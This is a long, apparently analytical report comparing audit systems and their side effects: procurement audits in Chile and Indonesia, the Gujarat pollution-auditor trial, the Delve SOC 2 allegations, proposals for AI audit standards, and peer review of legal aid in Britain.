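These figures understate the effect of an audit, because crossing the cutoff made an audit more likely but not certain. Scaling them up would imply that an audit cut the auction share by 38 to 49 points, but Gerardino and colleagues warn against relying on this estimate because the jump in audits was too small for a dependable calculation. Without this scaling, the fall is only about 4 points in the online appendix, which also includes cutoffs where the audit rate did not clearly jump. The fall in the next year was 4 to 5.5 points, which could be due to chance.

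The comptroller could not have found the cause in its own files because they listed infractions but not the checks behind them. In 2015 it agreed to run extra audits of 105 contracts at 18 public bodies, under the same protocol, and to record every check. Auditors made about 51 checks on each auction and about 19 on each comparable direct contract. They found about 4.5 infractions per auction and 1.8 per direct contract, and marked 24% of auctions and 12% of direct contracts for a formal investigation.

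Auditors found roughly nine infractions per hundred checks for both, so officials who ran auctions don't seem to have been more careless. They had more steps to complete, and each step gave the auditor another chance to find a mistake. In the model's terms, holding an auction had a positive entry in the government's f and a negative entry in the auditor's g.

Officials had reason to avoid such infractions, although few expected dismissal or prosecution. In a later survey of 213 purchasing officers, 73% ranked the consequences as at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary. They worried about reprimands, their careers and their professional standing. Gerardino and colleagues also looked for other explanations for the use of emergency contracts. Officials had no reason to expect less scrutiny the following year, and an audit took them a median of only five hours, too little for the workload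 to explain the change.

An auction is only a proxy for good purchasing, however. Gerardino and colleagues cite several studies in which officials with more discretion got better results, particularly in well-run states. Their own study is good evidence that an audit pushed officials against the policy it was meant to enforce, but weaker evidence that the public got worse value. New, large and out-of-region suppliers won fewer contracts after audits, which suggests favouritism but doesn't establish it. Prices rose by about 10% to 15%, but this estimate covers only some of the products sold in clear units such as litres or kilograms, and all such products made up 2.2% of spending.

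Gerardino and colleagues suggest several remedies, which their study did not test. Auditors could check only a sample of the steps in an auction, so that auctions and direct contracts face the same number of checks, or look much harder at whether a claimed emergency was real. They could also do more frequent audits of bodies that rely on direct contracts. All of these keep the audit but change what officials gain by avoiding auctions. Some have drawbacks, since an auditor who checks fewer steps will probably miss more infractions.

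### Indonesia: an audit that reduced theft

Audits did much better on village roads in Indonesia. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. Such a project normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the government's development audit agency. In randomly chosen subdistricts, villages learned before building began that the agency would definitely audit them. The auditors would go through the accounts, inspect the road and present their findings at an open village meeting.

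Olken had a separate team of engineers, rather than these auditors, measure the result. The team dug ten 40-centimetre-square core samples in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also surveyed local prices and asked villagers what wages the project had paid. Missing spending was the difference between the team's estimate of the road's cost and the cost the village had reported. Some material always disappears during construction, so Olken had four short test roads built to measure how much is lost without theft.

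Missing spending averaged 27.7 percentage points in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2 points in villages that expected one. The estimate is a little fragile, because one method of analysis reduces the difference to 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. When the calculation includes smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, the difference is about 9 points under every method. The threat of an audit alone seems to have reduced missing spending, because the effect was no larger in villages that auditors had already visited during construction. Olken estimated the net benefit of the audits at about $250 per village.

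Family members of the person running the road project were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on it in audited villages than elsewhere, and family members of village officials were 8 points more likely. These are large increases, since about 30% of all households had someone working on the road. The auditors did not look at who got the jobs. Olken suspected that officials were replacing one kind of corruption with another, but could not rule out that they hired relatives because they trusted them to work well.

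The auditors' own findings were mostly about procedure. They reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but it was typically an improperly kept ledger or a purchase without proper tenders, which would not support a prosecution. The paperwork checks were informative, even though this sounds like the kind of audit that Power criticised. Among audited villages, a score one standard deviation better on the auditors' administrative checklist was associated with 5.5 points less missing spending, whereas their score for the physical state of the road had no clear relation to it. The checklist kept some of its value as a proxy even though village officials had known for months that auditors would go through the accounts.

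### Why the results differ

Both sets of auditors relied heavily on documents, so a contrast between paperwork and direct tests can't explain why one audit backfired and the other worked. Some Indonesian officials also apparently moved towards what their auditors did not check, much as Chilean officials moved towards what theirs checked less.

The best explanation is probably that the two groups had different ways to respond to audits. For many purchases, a Chilean official could choose a lawful procedure with well under half the checks, and doing so gave up the competition that the government wanted. The Indonesian villages had settled the type of road, its design and its budget before they heard about the audit, so nobody could switch to a road that was harder to audit. The easiest honest way to get clean accounts was to buy the gravel the road needed. Village officials could still hire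 relatives, but those relatives might well build a decent road.

There was also more to gain in Java, where about a quarter of the money was missing, than in Chile, which the anti-corruption group Transparency International then ranked as the 20th least corrupt of 176 countries. A crude audit can do a lot of good where theft is common, but much less where it is rare.

The studies also measured different things. Olken measured how villages responded to the announcement of an audit, and collected the data before the final round of visits. In Chile, the effect grew during the year the auditors came, as officials learned which purchases drew the most checks. Villages that faced the same audit every year might learn its gaps too. Because Chile and Java differ in all these ways, two studies cannot show how much each difference matters.

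### Quality that no score includes

A critic could still object that some kinds of quality will never have an entry in g. Suppose that kindness is a third kind of effort in the care home, worth as much as physical care, so that f = (1, 3, 3). The most the home could achieve rises from 5 to 9.5. But an auditor who can't observe kindness can get no more than 5, however well the rest of the audit is designed. If kindness also competes for hours with the other tasks, a strong reward for those tasks will reduce it.

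Economists suggest two ways to encourage qualities such as kindness without measuring them. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose keeping rewards for measured work weak, so that people continue the unmeasured work they would do anyway. Gibbons adds that an employer can base rewards on judgement. At Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, workers earn piece rates, but about half their pay is a bonus based on their supervisor's opinion of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Courts can't verify such judgements and won't enforce a promise to reward them, so the arrangement lasts only while both sides value their reputations more than what they could gain by breaking it.

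A supervisor who sees the same people every day is well placed to make such judgements, unlike an auditor who comes once a year and has to defend every finding on appeal. So Gibbons's reply works mainly by giving part of the job to someone closer to the work.

The model also assumes that what people want is fixed, but Power's idea of colonisation was that audits can change it. If carers come to believe that good records are the point of the job, weakening the reward for records may not bring back the kindness. Neither the Chilean nor the Indonesian study followed people long enough to test this.

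Choosing a good g can also be difficult in practice, because designers need to know f first and may not agree on it. But rough knowledge of f is often enough. In the two-task example, an audit that weights care and paperwork equally works better than an audit of paperwork alone whenever effort on care is worth more than about 41% as much as effort on paperwork, and almost anyone choosing a care home would put the figure far higher.

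Someone also has to look for the distortion. Both studies found it using evidence that the ordinary audit did not produce. In Indonesia, that evidence came from asking households whether they had worked on the road and whether they were related to the officials. An audit office has little reason to collect such evidence if the people who pay for its work are content with clean reports. Some designers have therefore kept the measure and changed who pays the auditor, as in a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat.

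## The view that more independent and better-equipped auditors would fix it

A company that needs a private audit usually chooses the auditor, pays the bill and can hire another one next year. Regulators, much of the audit profession and many advocates of AI auditing see this as the main reason that bad services pass their audits. Auditors who want to keep a client have reason to be lenient, the client decides what they get to see, and loose standards let superficial work count as an audit. If this is right, reformers should start with auditors' independence, access and standards, and can leave many of the measures they use as they are.

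In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every third-party audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They meant private auditors, not state audit offices, which don't depend on the bodies they examine for their business.

### What an outside auditor needs

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared American audit systems in fields such as finance, health care, transport and environmental protection to see what AI auditing could learn from them. It found that the term "third-party" covered very different arrangements. For example, public agencies inspect nursing homes, while private firms test children's toys. Whether the auditor is public or private usually also determines whether the audited organisation funds it.

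They therefore examine five design choices behind the label. The first is what to audit and against which criteria. The second is who selects and pays the auditor, and how long one auditor may keep the same client. The third is how to give auditors the access they need, and possibly legal protection against retaliation. The fourth is who qualifies as an auditor and what rules auditors must follow in their work. The fifth is who sees the report and who must act on it. If a care home hires its own inspector, chooses which wing to show and doesn't share the report, the residents' families gain nothing from the audit.

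In 2022, proposed AI laws dealt mostly with what an audit should contain. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress, listed what a company's impact assessment had to cover but left the company to carry it out. Raji and colleagues object that people inside a company tend to look at what concerns its customers and regulators. A firm that makes policing software puts the concerns of the police who buy it ahead of those of the neighbourhoods they patrol. Internal auditors can also come to focus on whatever is easy to measure. Critics accused Twitter and Facebook of concentrating on narrow questions of fairness and giving less attention to privacy and misinformation, which are harder to measure.

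This view offers a different explanation for much of what Power described. Auditors may check what is convenient for the company that employs them, in which case a different employer could ask them to check something else. But independence doesn't always help with the choice of what to check. The face-recognition company Clearview AI advertised 100% accuracy across all demographic groups, using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this figure had no bearing on how Clearview had collected its pictures of people's faces, which had led to legal action in several places. Even a fully independent auditor could have confirmed the accuracy figure and missed the problem with how the pictures were collected.

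### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence for this view comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. In the part of the scheme that Duflo and colleagues studied, a private auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the plant and the regulator.

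The scheme's rules already included much of what reformers ask for. Audit teams needed scientific degrees and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification over inaccurate reports. But plants still chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anybody checked the auditors' work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. Auditors and plants said that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, then roughly $200. At such prices many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

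The trial covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the others carried on as before.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central pool whatever the report said, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of these back-checks but not when one would happen.

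In the second year the fee also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check, divided it by the usual spread of back-check readings, and averaged the results into one score per auditor. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, which can explain a single mismatch, but an auditor whose readings are repeatedly low is probably not reporting what the instruments show. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

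Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old rules. The results are clearest for airborne particles, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old rules reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants. They reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the back-checkers found 59% over.

A cluster of readings just under a limit can arise without cheating, if plants clean up exactly as much as the law demands or a friendly regulator has set the limit at a level most plants already met. In either case the back-checks would have clustered there too, and they did not. The back-checkers also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported, so apparently some auditors hadn't measured at all and had just written down a number that would attract no attention.

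| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checkers' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how much more often auditors than back-checkers reported a reading within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, though the 39% in the table suggests that some auditors kept inventing readings. The improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules.

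Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants under the new rules. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the smaller estimate for air could be due to chance. Much of the effect comes from a few extreme readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

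Only the dirtiest plants seem to have cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to act against extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Honest reports changed behaviour where plants expected the regulator to act on them. In a state with a passive regulator, the same reform might have made reports accurate without reducing pollution.

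### How far the result carries

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't establish which of them worked. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checks a well-paid auditor, the auditor can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Back-checks alone do little while auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. The bonus probably helped, because reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped just when the bonus began, but the researchers had no randomly chosen comparison group without a bonus. A government that adopts only one part, such as central payment, has no good reason to expect the same result.

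The trial also lasted just two years. Over a longer period, back-checkers might start colluding with auditors. Plants in both groups knew the audit dates in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly on those days. Each year roughly 30% of plants filed no report, perhaps including some of the worst.

A more important limit is that the reform did not have to find a good measure. The High Court's scheme already required auditors to measure pollution itself, and the reform got them to report it honestly. If the scheme had instead asked whether each plant had an environmental policy and a trained manager, auditors could have reported truthfully while plants poisoned the river.

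Suppose a council applied all these reforms to auditors who count care plans, assigning them at random, paying them from a pool and sending somebody to recount a fifth of the files. Any auditor who had been making up numbers would probably stop. But in the invented example of 100 providers, the auditor who checked records was already honest, so 18% of the providers that passed would still be poor.

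The Chilean audits support the same point. The schools and hospitals did not hire the national comptroller and could not replace it, so its auditors had no client to please. Their checks still discouraged officials from using auctions.

Back-checks also work only when a second person can repeat the measurement and get much the same answer. Two chemists who sample the same waste pipe should roughly agree, but Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found that two senior doctors who review the same hospital death often don't, so a bonus for agreeing with the back-checker would mostly reward luck. Reviewers would also learn to give the answer they expected a colleague to give. If only part of an audit can be back-checked, Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that auditors on an accuracy bonus will put their effort into that part and neglect the rest. With a bonus like Gujarat's, a care-home auditor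 could therefore count files very accurately and stop paying attention to the residents.

Defenders of the view reasonably argue that whoever pays for an audit also influences its criteria. A council paying for a care-home audit can ask for unannounced visits at lunchtime, which the home's owner probably won't do. Outsiders may also ask questions that never occurred to the official auditor. Raji and colleagues give the example of NIST, the American government's standards institute, which regularly tests face-recognition software but for years did not compare error rates between demographic groups. It began to do so only after *Gender Shades*, an outside audit by the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaigning research group. NIST then found that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

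NIST is a public agency with no need to please software companies, but its independence had not been enough to make it ask the right question, which other outsiders raised instead. This is a reason to want many kinds of auditor with different interests, not just a change in who pays a single official one.

### Delve

The allegations against Delve concern another market in which the client pays. Delve helps companies obtain security reports, particularly SOC 2 reports. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Large American businesses often want one before they trust a supplier with data. In January 2026 Delve claimed more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Some of these customers handle patients' health records.

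In March 2026 a former client of Delve, writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself and that the accounting firms signed them without real checks. DeepDelver also alleged that clients could adopt ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place.

Much of the evidence comes from a spreadsheet, open to anyone with the link, that gave access to hundreds of draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 drafts, of which 493 contained the same sentence about security software on staff computers. Some already included the auditor's verdict and test results, even though the client had not yet described its systems. For 259 clients, the drafts covered how controls had worked over a period of months. According to every one of these drafts, the auditor could not test the response to security incidents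 because none had occurred, and the same word was missing from that sentence each time. Also according to the drafts, none of the 259 clients had lost a customer or made a significant change in key staff.

Delve denies the allegations. Its founders blamed a "targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). They said the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context, and defended policy templates as standard across the industry. But they conceded the company "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports. They apologised to customers and offered free new audits from a different network of auditors. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted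 ways with it.

The allegations remain unproven. Shared wording by itself is weak evidence, since auditors use templates and many small software companies have similar systems. Conclusions that come before the evidence are much harder to explain, although these were drafts that an auditor could in principle have revised before signing.

If the allegations are true, this was falsification, and much of the Gujarat package would apply. Under it, Delve's customers would no longer get their auditor through the company that also prepared their evidence, and somebody would repeat a sample of the tests. DeepDelver's employer bargained Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000, including a second certification and a test of the employer's defences against hackers. As in Gujarat, a buyer might have wondered how much checking such a low price could pay for.

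In both cases, a reader with one report would have had little reason for suspicion. A chimney just under the limit is plausible, and so is a small company that had no security incidents in three months. The pattern appears only when somebody compares hundreds of reports. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises companies to be curious when they see "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations, but SOC 2 reports are confidential, so a customer normally sees only its own supplier's report. A regulator or professional body that received all of them could easily compare them, which is a practical reason to think carefully about who gets to see audit reports.

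Accountants do review other firms' work, through a programme run by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes plans to monitor these reviews in a more structured way when the firm under review produces SOC 2 reports. A firm whose work is poor may have to let an outside party review engagements it has already completed. This resembles a back-check, but the reviewer mainly checks whether the auditor followed the profession's standards, whereas the engineers in Gujarat went back to the plant and took a new reading.

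Even an entirely honest SOC 2 report would still be an audit of the supplier's controls. A supplier could follow all its security procedures and still have an unnoticed software flaw that let somebody steal a hospital's patient records.

### Who sets the standards

Many advocates of independent AI auditing also want a body to decide what auditors must do. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim and colleagues (2025) argue that publishing more standards is not enough and can do harm if the standards are inconsistent and companies ignore them. They propose a permanent board that would develop auditing methods and revise them as AI changes. Audits would also cover how a company develops a system, because an examination of the finished product can come too late or miss too much.

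A board could make it harder for companies to shop around for the easiest standard. It could also require every auditor to adopt an improvement at once, whereas an auditor who adopted it alone would lose clients to cheaper rivals. But a board that picked a poor proxy would spread it across a whole industry, and auditors who knew better might have to use it anyway. ISO 9001 shows that a standard can be clear and widely used without covering product quality. The case for a board therefore depends on whether it would test its measures against results and drop the ones that fail. It also depends on who sits on the board, because audit firms and AI companies both gain from criteria that are quick to check.

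Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, expect accounting and consulting firms to have a large influence whatever the law says, because these firms already have the staff, the clients and a recognised way of giving an opinion. Researchers had spent years developing ways to investigate what an algorithm does to people, and Terzis and colleagues warn that these methods could lose out to the firms' standard routines or get lost among subcontractors and tight deadlines. The market could produce this result even if every auditor were honest.

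Their main examples are Britain's Online Safety Act and the European Union's Digital Services Act. The European law requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. Auditors have a right of access to relevant data and premises, and their fee can't depend on the result. Platforms must publish the reports, with some confidential material removed, and respond to any criticism in them. Compared with the scheme that failed in Gujarat, the law adds publication and better access. But the platform still picks and pays its auditor, and the law doesn't provide for routine back-checks.

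Other outsiders could partly fill that gap. The Act lets approved researchers obtain platforms' data, and they might find that an auditor's conclusion was wrong. In 2022, Raji and colleagues criticized the Act for reserving this access for academics, when journalists and campaign groups had helped expose some of the most serious harms from algorithms.

The first audit reports, many of them written by large accounting firms, came out in late 2024. They contained negative conclusions about some of the platforms' duties, which counts against the most cynical prediction, that platforms paying for their own audits would simply buy a clean result. These conclusions do less to answer Terzis and colleagues, because the auditor judges whether a platform meets its legal duties, and one of the most important is to assess the risks its service creates and act on them. An auditor can confirm that a platform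 has documented the risks to teenagers and listed measures in response without finding out whether teenagers are any safer.

The accounting profession is also moving into AI outside the platforms. In October 2026 the AICPA announced a partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organizations describe their certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. A company about to buy an AI agent may want such a review, but a person whose insurance claim the agent denies faces a different risk, and an auditor would need other criteria to examine it.

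## The view that quality must be judged by people who do the work

An honest auditor with full access must still be able to tell good work from bad. Anyone can check that a solicitor wrote to a client within a week, but judging whether the letter gave the right advice requires knowing the law. Some people therefore think that practitioners should judge each other's work, as in peer review. Legal aid in Britain is a good test of this idea, because the people who run it tried a checklist first and have now used peer review for more than twenty years.

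### O'Neill's case for informed judgement

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the argument in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. By then Britain was holding its public services to account with targets, league tables and detailed records, a trend Power had called the audit explosion. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, agreed that professionals should answer for their work but thought these methods often damaged it. She wanted "intelligent accountability" instead. Professionals would describe their successes and failures to independent people, who would have enough time and experience to assess the evidence and would report on it.

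She starts from the claim that every profession has its own aim, such as caring for patients or teaching children, and that this aim cannot be reduced to hitting targets. Once rewards depend on indicators, professionals pursue the indicators instead. A school may pick an exam board with easier papers, and a hospital may favour the operations that shorten its waiting list fastest.

Economists would accept all this and look for a better indicator, but O'Neill (2005), in *Assessment, Public Accountability and Trust*, doubts that they would find one, because earlier replacements had perverse effects of their own. One problem is that many indicators add up things with no common unit. School league tables treat an A in one subject as equal to an A in another, although there is little evidence that the two represent the same achievement. This is a good objection to league tables but not to every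 indicator. Gujarat's auditors measured particles in milligrams per cubic metre, and their readings became useful once the auditors had a reason to report honestly.

Her proposal also requires judges who can recognise quality that they cannot reduce to a checklist. O'Neill implies that they can but does not argue for it. It seems plausible, since an experienced solicitor may see at once, without having a rule for it, that a colleague has argued the wrong point. The judges must also agree reasonably often, or the verdict will depend on who gives it. They must be willing to criticise people in their own line of work and to report in terms the public can understand.

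Sceptics may ask why anyone should trust practitioners to judge quality. O'Neill replies that every system of accountability requires trust somewhere, because people who rely on an indicator are trusting whoever designed it and collected the figures. That is fair, but it doesn't show whether practitioners deserve the trust. In a later lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill said that research on which systems produce trustworthy work would be far more useful than surveys of public trust. Some research of this kind exists on legal aid.

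### A checklist for legal advice

Under legal aid, the state pays solicitors and advice agencies to help people who could not otherwise afford legal advice. Clients often can't tell whether the advice was right, and the officials who pay for it were not present when it was given.

In the 1990s the Legal Aid Board, which ran legal aid in England and Wales, assessed advisers' files against "transaction criteria". *Developing outcome measures for the assessment of quality and competence*, a research paper written for the Board in about 1997, describes these as lists of the basic information that a competent practitioner's file should contain. Each area of law had its own list. Since the same items should appear on every file of a given type, an assessor could check a sample of files for them.

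Suppose a tenant is facing eviction. Under the criteria, an assessor might check whether the file records the date of the landlord's notice, the amount of rent owed and an explanation of the tenant's options. All three could be on file even though the notice was invalid and the adviser had missed this. The assessor could confirm from the criteria that the expected steps were recorded, but could not tell whether the advice was right.

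The Legal Services Commission, which replaced the Board in 2000, required its civil suppliers to hold a Quality Mark. Its auditors looked at things such as how an organisation managed its staff and met clients' needs. The National Audit Office's *Community Legal Service* (2002) reports that suppliers generally did not fail these audits. The audits still had some value, because applicants who would have struggled tended to withdraw. But the Commission's separate cost audits put 35% of suppliers in the lowest category, for overclaiming by more than 20%, and these suppliers could keep their Quality Mark. Two suppliers told the National Audit Office that the process did not measure what happened to clients. By then the Commission was developing peer review to assess the quality of the work itself.

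### Four ways of judging the same advice

The research behind that decision came from a trial of new legal aid contracts between 1997 and 1999. *Quality and Cost* (Moorhead, Sherr and colleagues, 2001) reported the full results, which three of the researchers later used to compare solicitors with advisers who were not lawyers. Their paper, *Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003), describes 143 organisations, of which 43 were charities and other non-profit agencies staffed almost entirely by non-lawyers. The work was mostly advice on problems such as debt, housing, employment and welfare benefits.

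For the peer review, the researchers chose seven solicitors from 170 applicants and trained them for two days. The researchers picked closed files at random within each organisation, and the solicitors read them and graded them on a five-point scale. The middle grade, "threshold competence", was the minimum acceptable standard.

The researchers also recruited four people from acting and market research to pose as clients. The organisations had agreed to such visits but did not know when one would happen. Each visitor arrived with a scripted problem and afterwards wrote down how the adviser treated them and what advice they received. The peer reviewers then judged the advice. The researchers also sent a questionnaire to 3,052 real clients, of whom 28% gave usable replies, and collected the results of 82,705 closed cases.

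| Method | Non-lawyer agencies | Solicitors |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review: files above threshold competence | 41% | 24% |
| Peer review: files below threshold competence | 25% | 25% |
| Clients who rated the service very good or excellent | 76% | 70% |
| Actors' visits with problems getting an appointment or advice | 5 of 12 | 5 of 33 |

The non-lawyers did better on peer review, client opinion and case results. In welfare benefits cases, a solicitor was only about a quarter as likely as a non-lawyer agency to get money for the client, after allowing for differences between the cases. The gap in client satisfaction was small and could be due to chance. The non-lawyers' work cost about twice as much per case, partly because their contracts rewarded them for spending time.

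The actors' visits, by contrast, raised more concerns about advice from the non-lawyer agencies than from the solicitors, though this difference too could be due to chance. Moorhead and colleagues explain that volunteers often handled the first interview at these agencies, while specialists did the casework that ended up in the files. A reviewer who read only files would have missed some of the worst advice, as well as the people who gave up before anyone opened a file for them.

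Each method had practical limits for checking individual firms. *Developing outcome measures* had already warned that few firms handle enough similar cases for a fair comparison of results. A quick result isn't always a good one, since delay can help a client in an immigration case. Clients can say whether an adviser listened, but usually not whether the adviser knew the law. Actors can test a first interview but can't easily take an invented problem through a tribunal.

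Sherr and Paterson, in *Professional Competence, Peer Review and Quality Assurance* (2008), add that watching lawyers in court wastes reviewers' time when hearings are postponed, and that judges had shown little enthusiasm for assessing the lawyers who appear before them. Closed files are easy to obtain, and a reviewer can judge each case on its own facts without needing hundreds of similar ones. Reviewers can also judge whether the advice was right, which the transaction criteria did not allow. These advantages explain why peer review took over, although reviewers ended up reading files partly for convenience, as auditors usually do.

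The change was gradual. The Legal Services Commission's supplier newsletter *Focus 35* (2001) still carried an update on the transaction criteria, alongside news of planned mystery shopping.

### How a reviewer marks a file

The organisation that runs the scheme picks closed files at random, and a lawyer who practises in the same area of law scores each one against about twenty criteria. Some resemble items on the old checklist, such as whether the adviser kept the client informed. Others cover how legally correct the advice was, how well the work served what the client reasonably wanted, and whether the adviser harmed the client's position. Sherr and Paterson say the number of criteria came from trial and error. A longer list covers more, but reviewers get through fewer files and become less consistent.

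The reviewer then uses judgement, rather than an average of the scores, to give the file an overall mark from one to five. A solicitor who was polite, prompt and thorough but missed the deadline for a claim might score well on nearly every criterion and still deserve to fail. In the economists' terms, an average fixes the weight of each task in advance, but a reviewer can change the weights to suit the case.

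The organisers have a second person mark some of the same files to check how consistent the reviewers are. In an early Scottish trial on the files of public defenders, the salaried lawyers who represent people accused of crimes, one of the two reviewers failed many more files than the other. When they compared the files both had marked, they found they disagreed about what to do when a file didn't mention something and about how good a file had to be to pass. They agreed rules on both points and then marked a further set of files much more consistently.

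### What reviewers found

Scotland introduced peer review for civil legal aid after lawyers accepted it in return for higher fees. In the first cycle, which began in 2004, reviewers read 7,122 files from 1,514 practitioners and covered nearly every firm that did this work. On average, a reviewer failed 9.7% of files. A firm that did badly got an extended review on its own premises by two other reviewers, who could ask for any legal aid file. Of the 36 firms that reached that stage, 15 then faced a final review, but five of those left the scheme instead. The most common faults were poor communication and mistakes in applying or explaining the legal aid rules, while wrong advice on the law was relatively uncommon.

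By November 2006, reviewers in England and Wales had assessed 1,016 civil providers. They failed 207, or about 20%, and rated only 38 excellent. The higher failure rate doesn't show that English and Welsh advisers were worse than Scottish ones. Scotland's scheme for public defenders, at least, set its pass mark at the legal test for professional negligence, which England and Wales did not use. The English and Welsh figure also counts organisations rather than files.

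Civil suppliers needed the Quality Mark to get a contract, so most or all of those 207 providers had presumably passed its audit, which suppliers rarely failed. If the Commission sent reviewers mainly to providers it was worried about, the 20% figure would overstate the problem, but the reviewers would still have found poor work by providers that had passed the audit.

### Whether another reviewer would agree

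Sherr and Paterson took a preliminary look at the Scottish files that two people had marked. The markers agreed on the overall score in two-thirds of cases, and in over 85% they agreed on whether the file should pass.

These figures overstate how consistently the reviewers marked, because most files got the same mark. About 10% failed, 10% earned a distinction and 80% got an ordinary pass. Two reviewers who assigned marks at random in those proportions would agree on pass or fail about 82% of the time (0.903² + 0.097²) and on the overall score about 66% of the time (0.80² + 0.10² + 0.10²). The real reviewers did only slightly better. This calculation assumes that the double-marked files were typical. If they included unusually many borderline cases, chance agreement would have been lower and the real figures would be more impressive. Some reviewers also gave half marks, which made exact agreement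 harder. Even so, one reviewer's mark on one file deserves little weight.

The scheme's defenders can reply that no firm loses a contract over one mark. A verdict rests on a set of files, and in Scotland a firm also had to do badly with more than one reviewer. Random errors tend to cancel out over many files, but a harsh reviewer is harsh on the whole set, and only a second reviewer can correct for that.

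The 17 Scottish reviewers did vary in severity. After six months, only eight of them failed files at a rate within four percentage points of the group's average. By the end of the cycle, after regular meetings to compare their marking, 14 of the remaining 16 did. Some of this narrowing would have happened without the meetings, because a percentage based on more files varies less by chance. And with an average near 10%, the four-point range would include both a reviewer who failed 6% of files and one who failed 14%, more than twice the rate.

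Training can also make reviewers agree on a mistaken standard. In the contract trial, solicitors challenged whether the client owed the money at all in 31% of debt cases, while non-lawyers did so in 4% and usually negotiated with the creditors to reschedule the debts. A panel drawn entirely from one group might agree that the other group's approach was poor, and double marking would not reveal the bias. Case results and clients' opinions are a useful check on the reviewers. In 2002 the National Audit Office recommended that the Commission ask clients directly about the service. The Commission had declined to do so, arguing that clients could judge only how advisers treated them, not the quality of the work.

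### Whether lawyers protect lawyers

Members of a profession have a reason to go easy on each other. The contract trial is some evidence that they don't, because all seven reviewers were solicitors who knew whose work they were reading, and they rated the non-lawyers more highly. However, Moorhead and colleagues had looked for solicitors with experience in both kinds of organisation, who may have been more sympathetic to non-lawyers than most solicitors. The 207 failures in England and Wales also suggest that lawyers will mark other lawyers down when someone outside the profession commissions the review and acts on the result.

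Reviewers can also have the opposite motive, since the firm they are judging may compete with theirs. For this reason, Scottish reviewers did not normally assess firms in their own area. But a reviewer from outside the area may not know how the local courts work. When Scottish lawyers tested the criteria for criminal cases, they put most of their serious disagreements down to differences in knowledge and local legal culture.

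### Firms that learn to write more down

Peer reviewers avoid some of the weaknesses of a checklist, but they still depend on what the adviser chose to record. Sherr and Paterson expected the scheme to put pressure on lawyers to keep better files and thought this might raise its cost. The reviewers also published guides to the faults they often found, which were very popular with firms and could help them improve their advice or just their paperwork.

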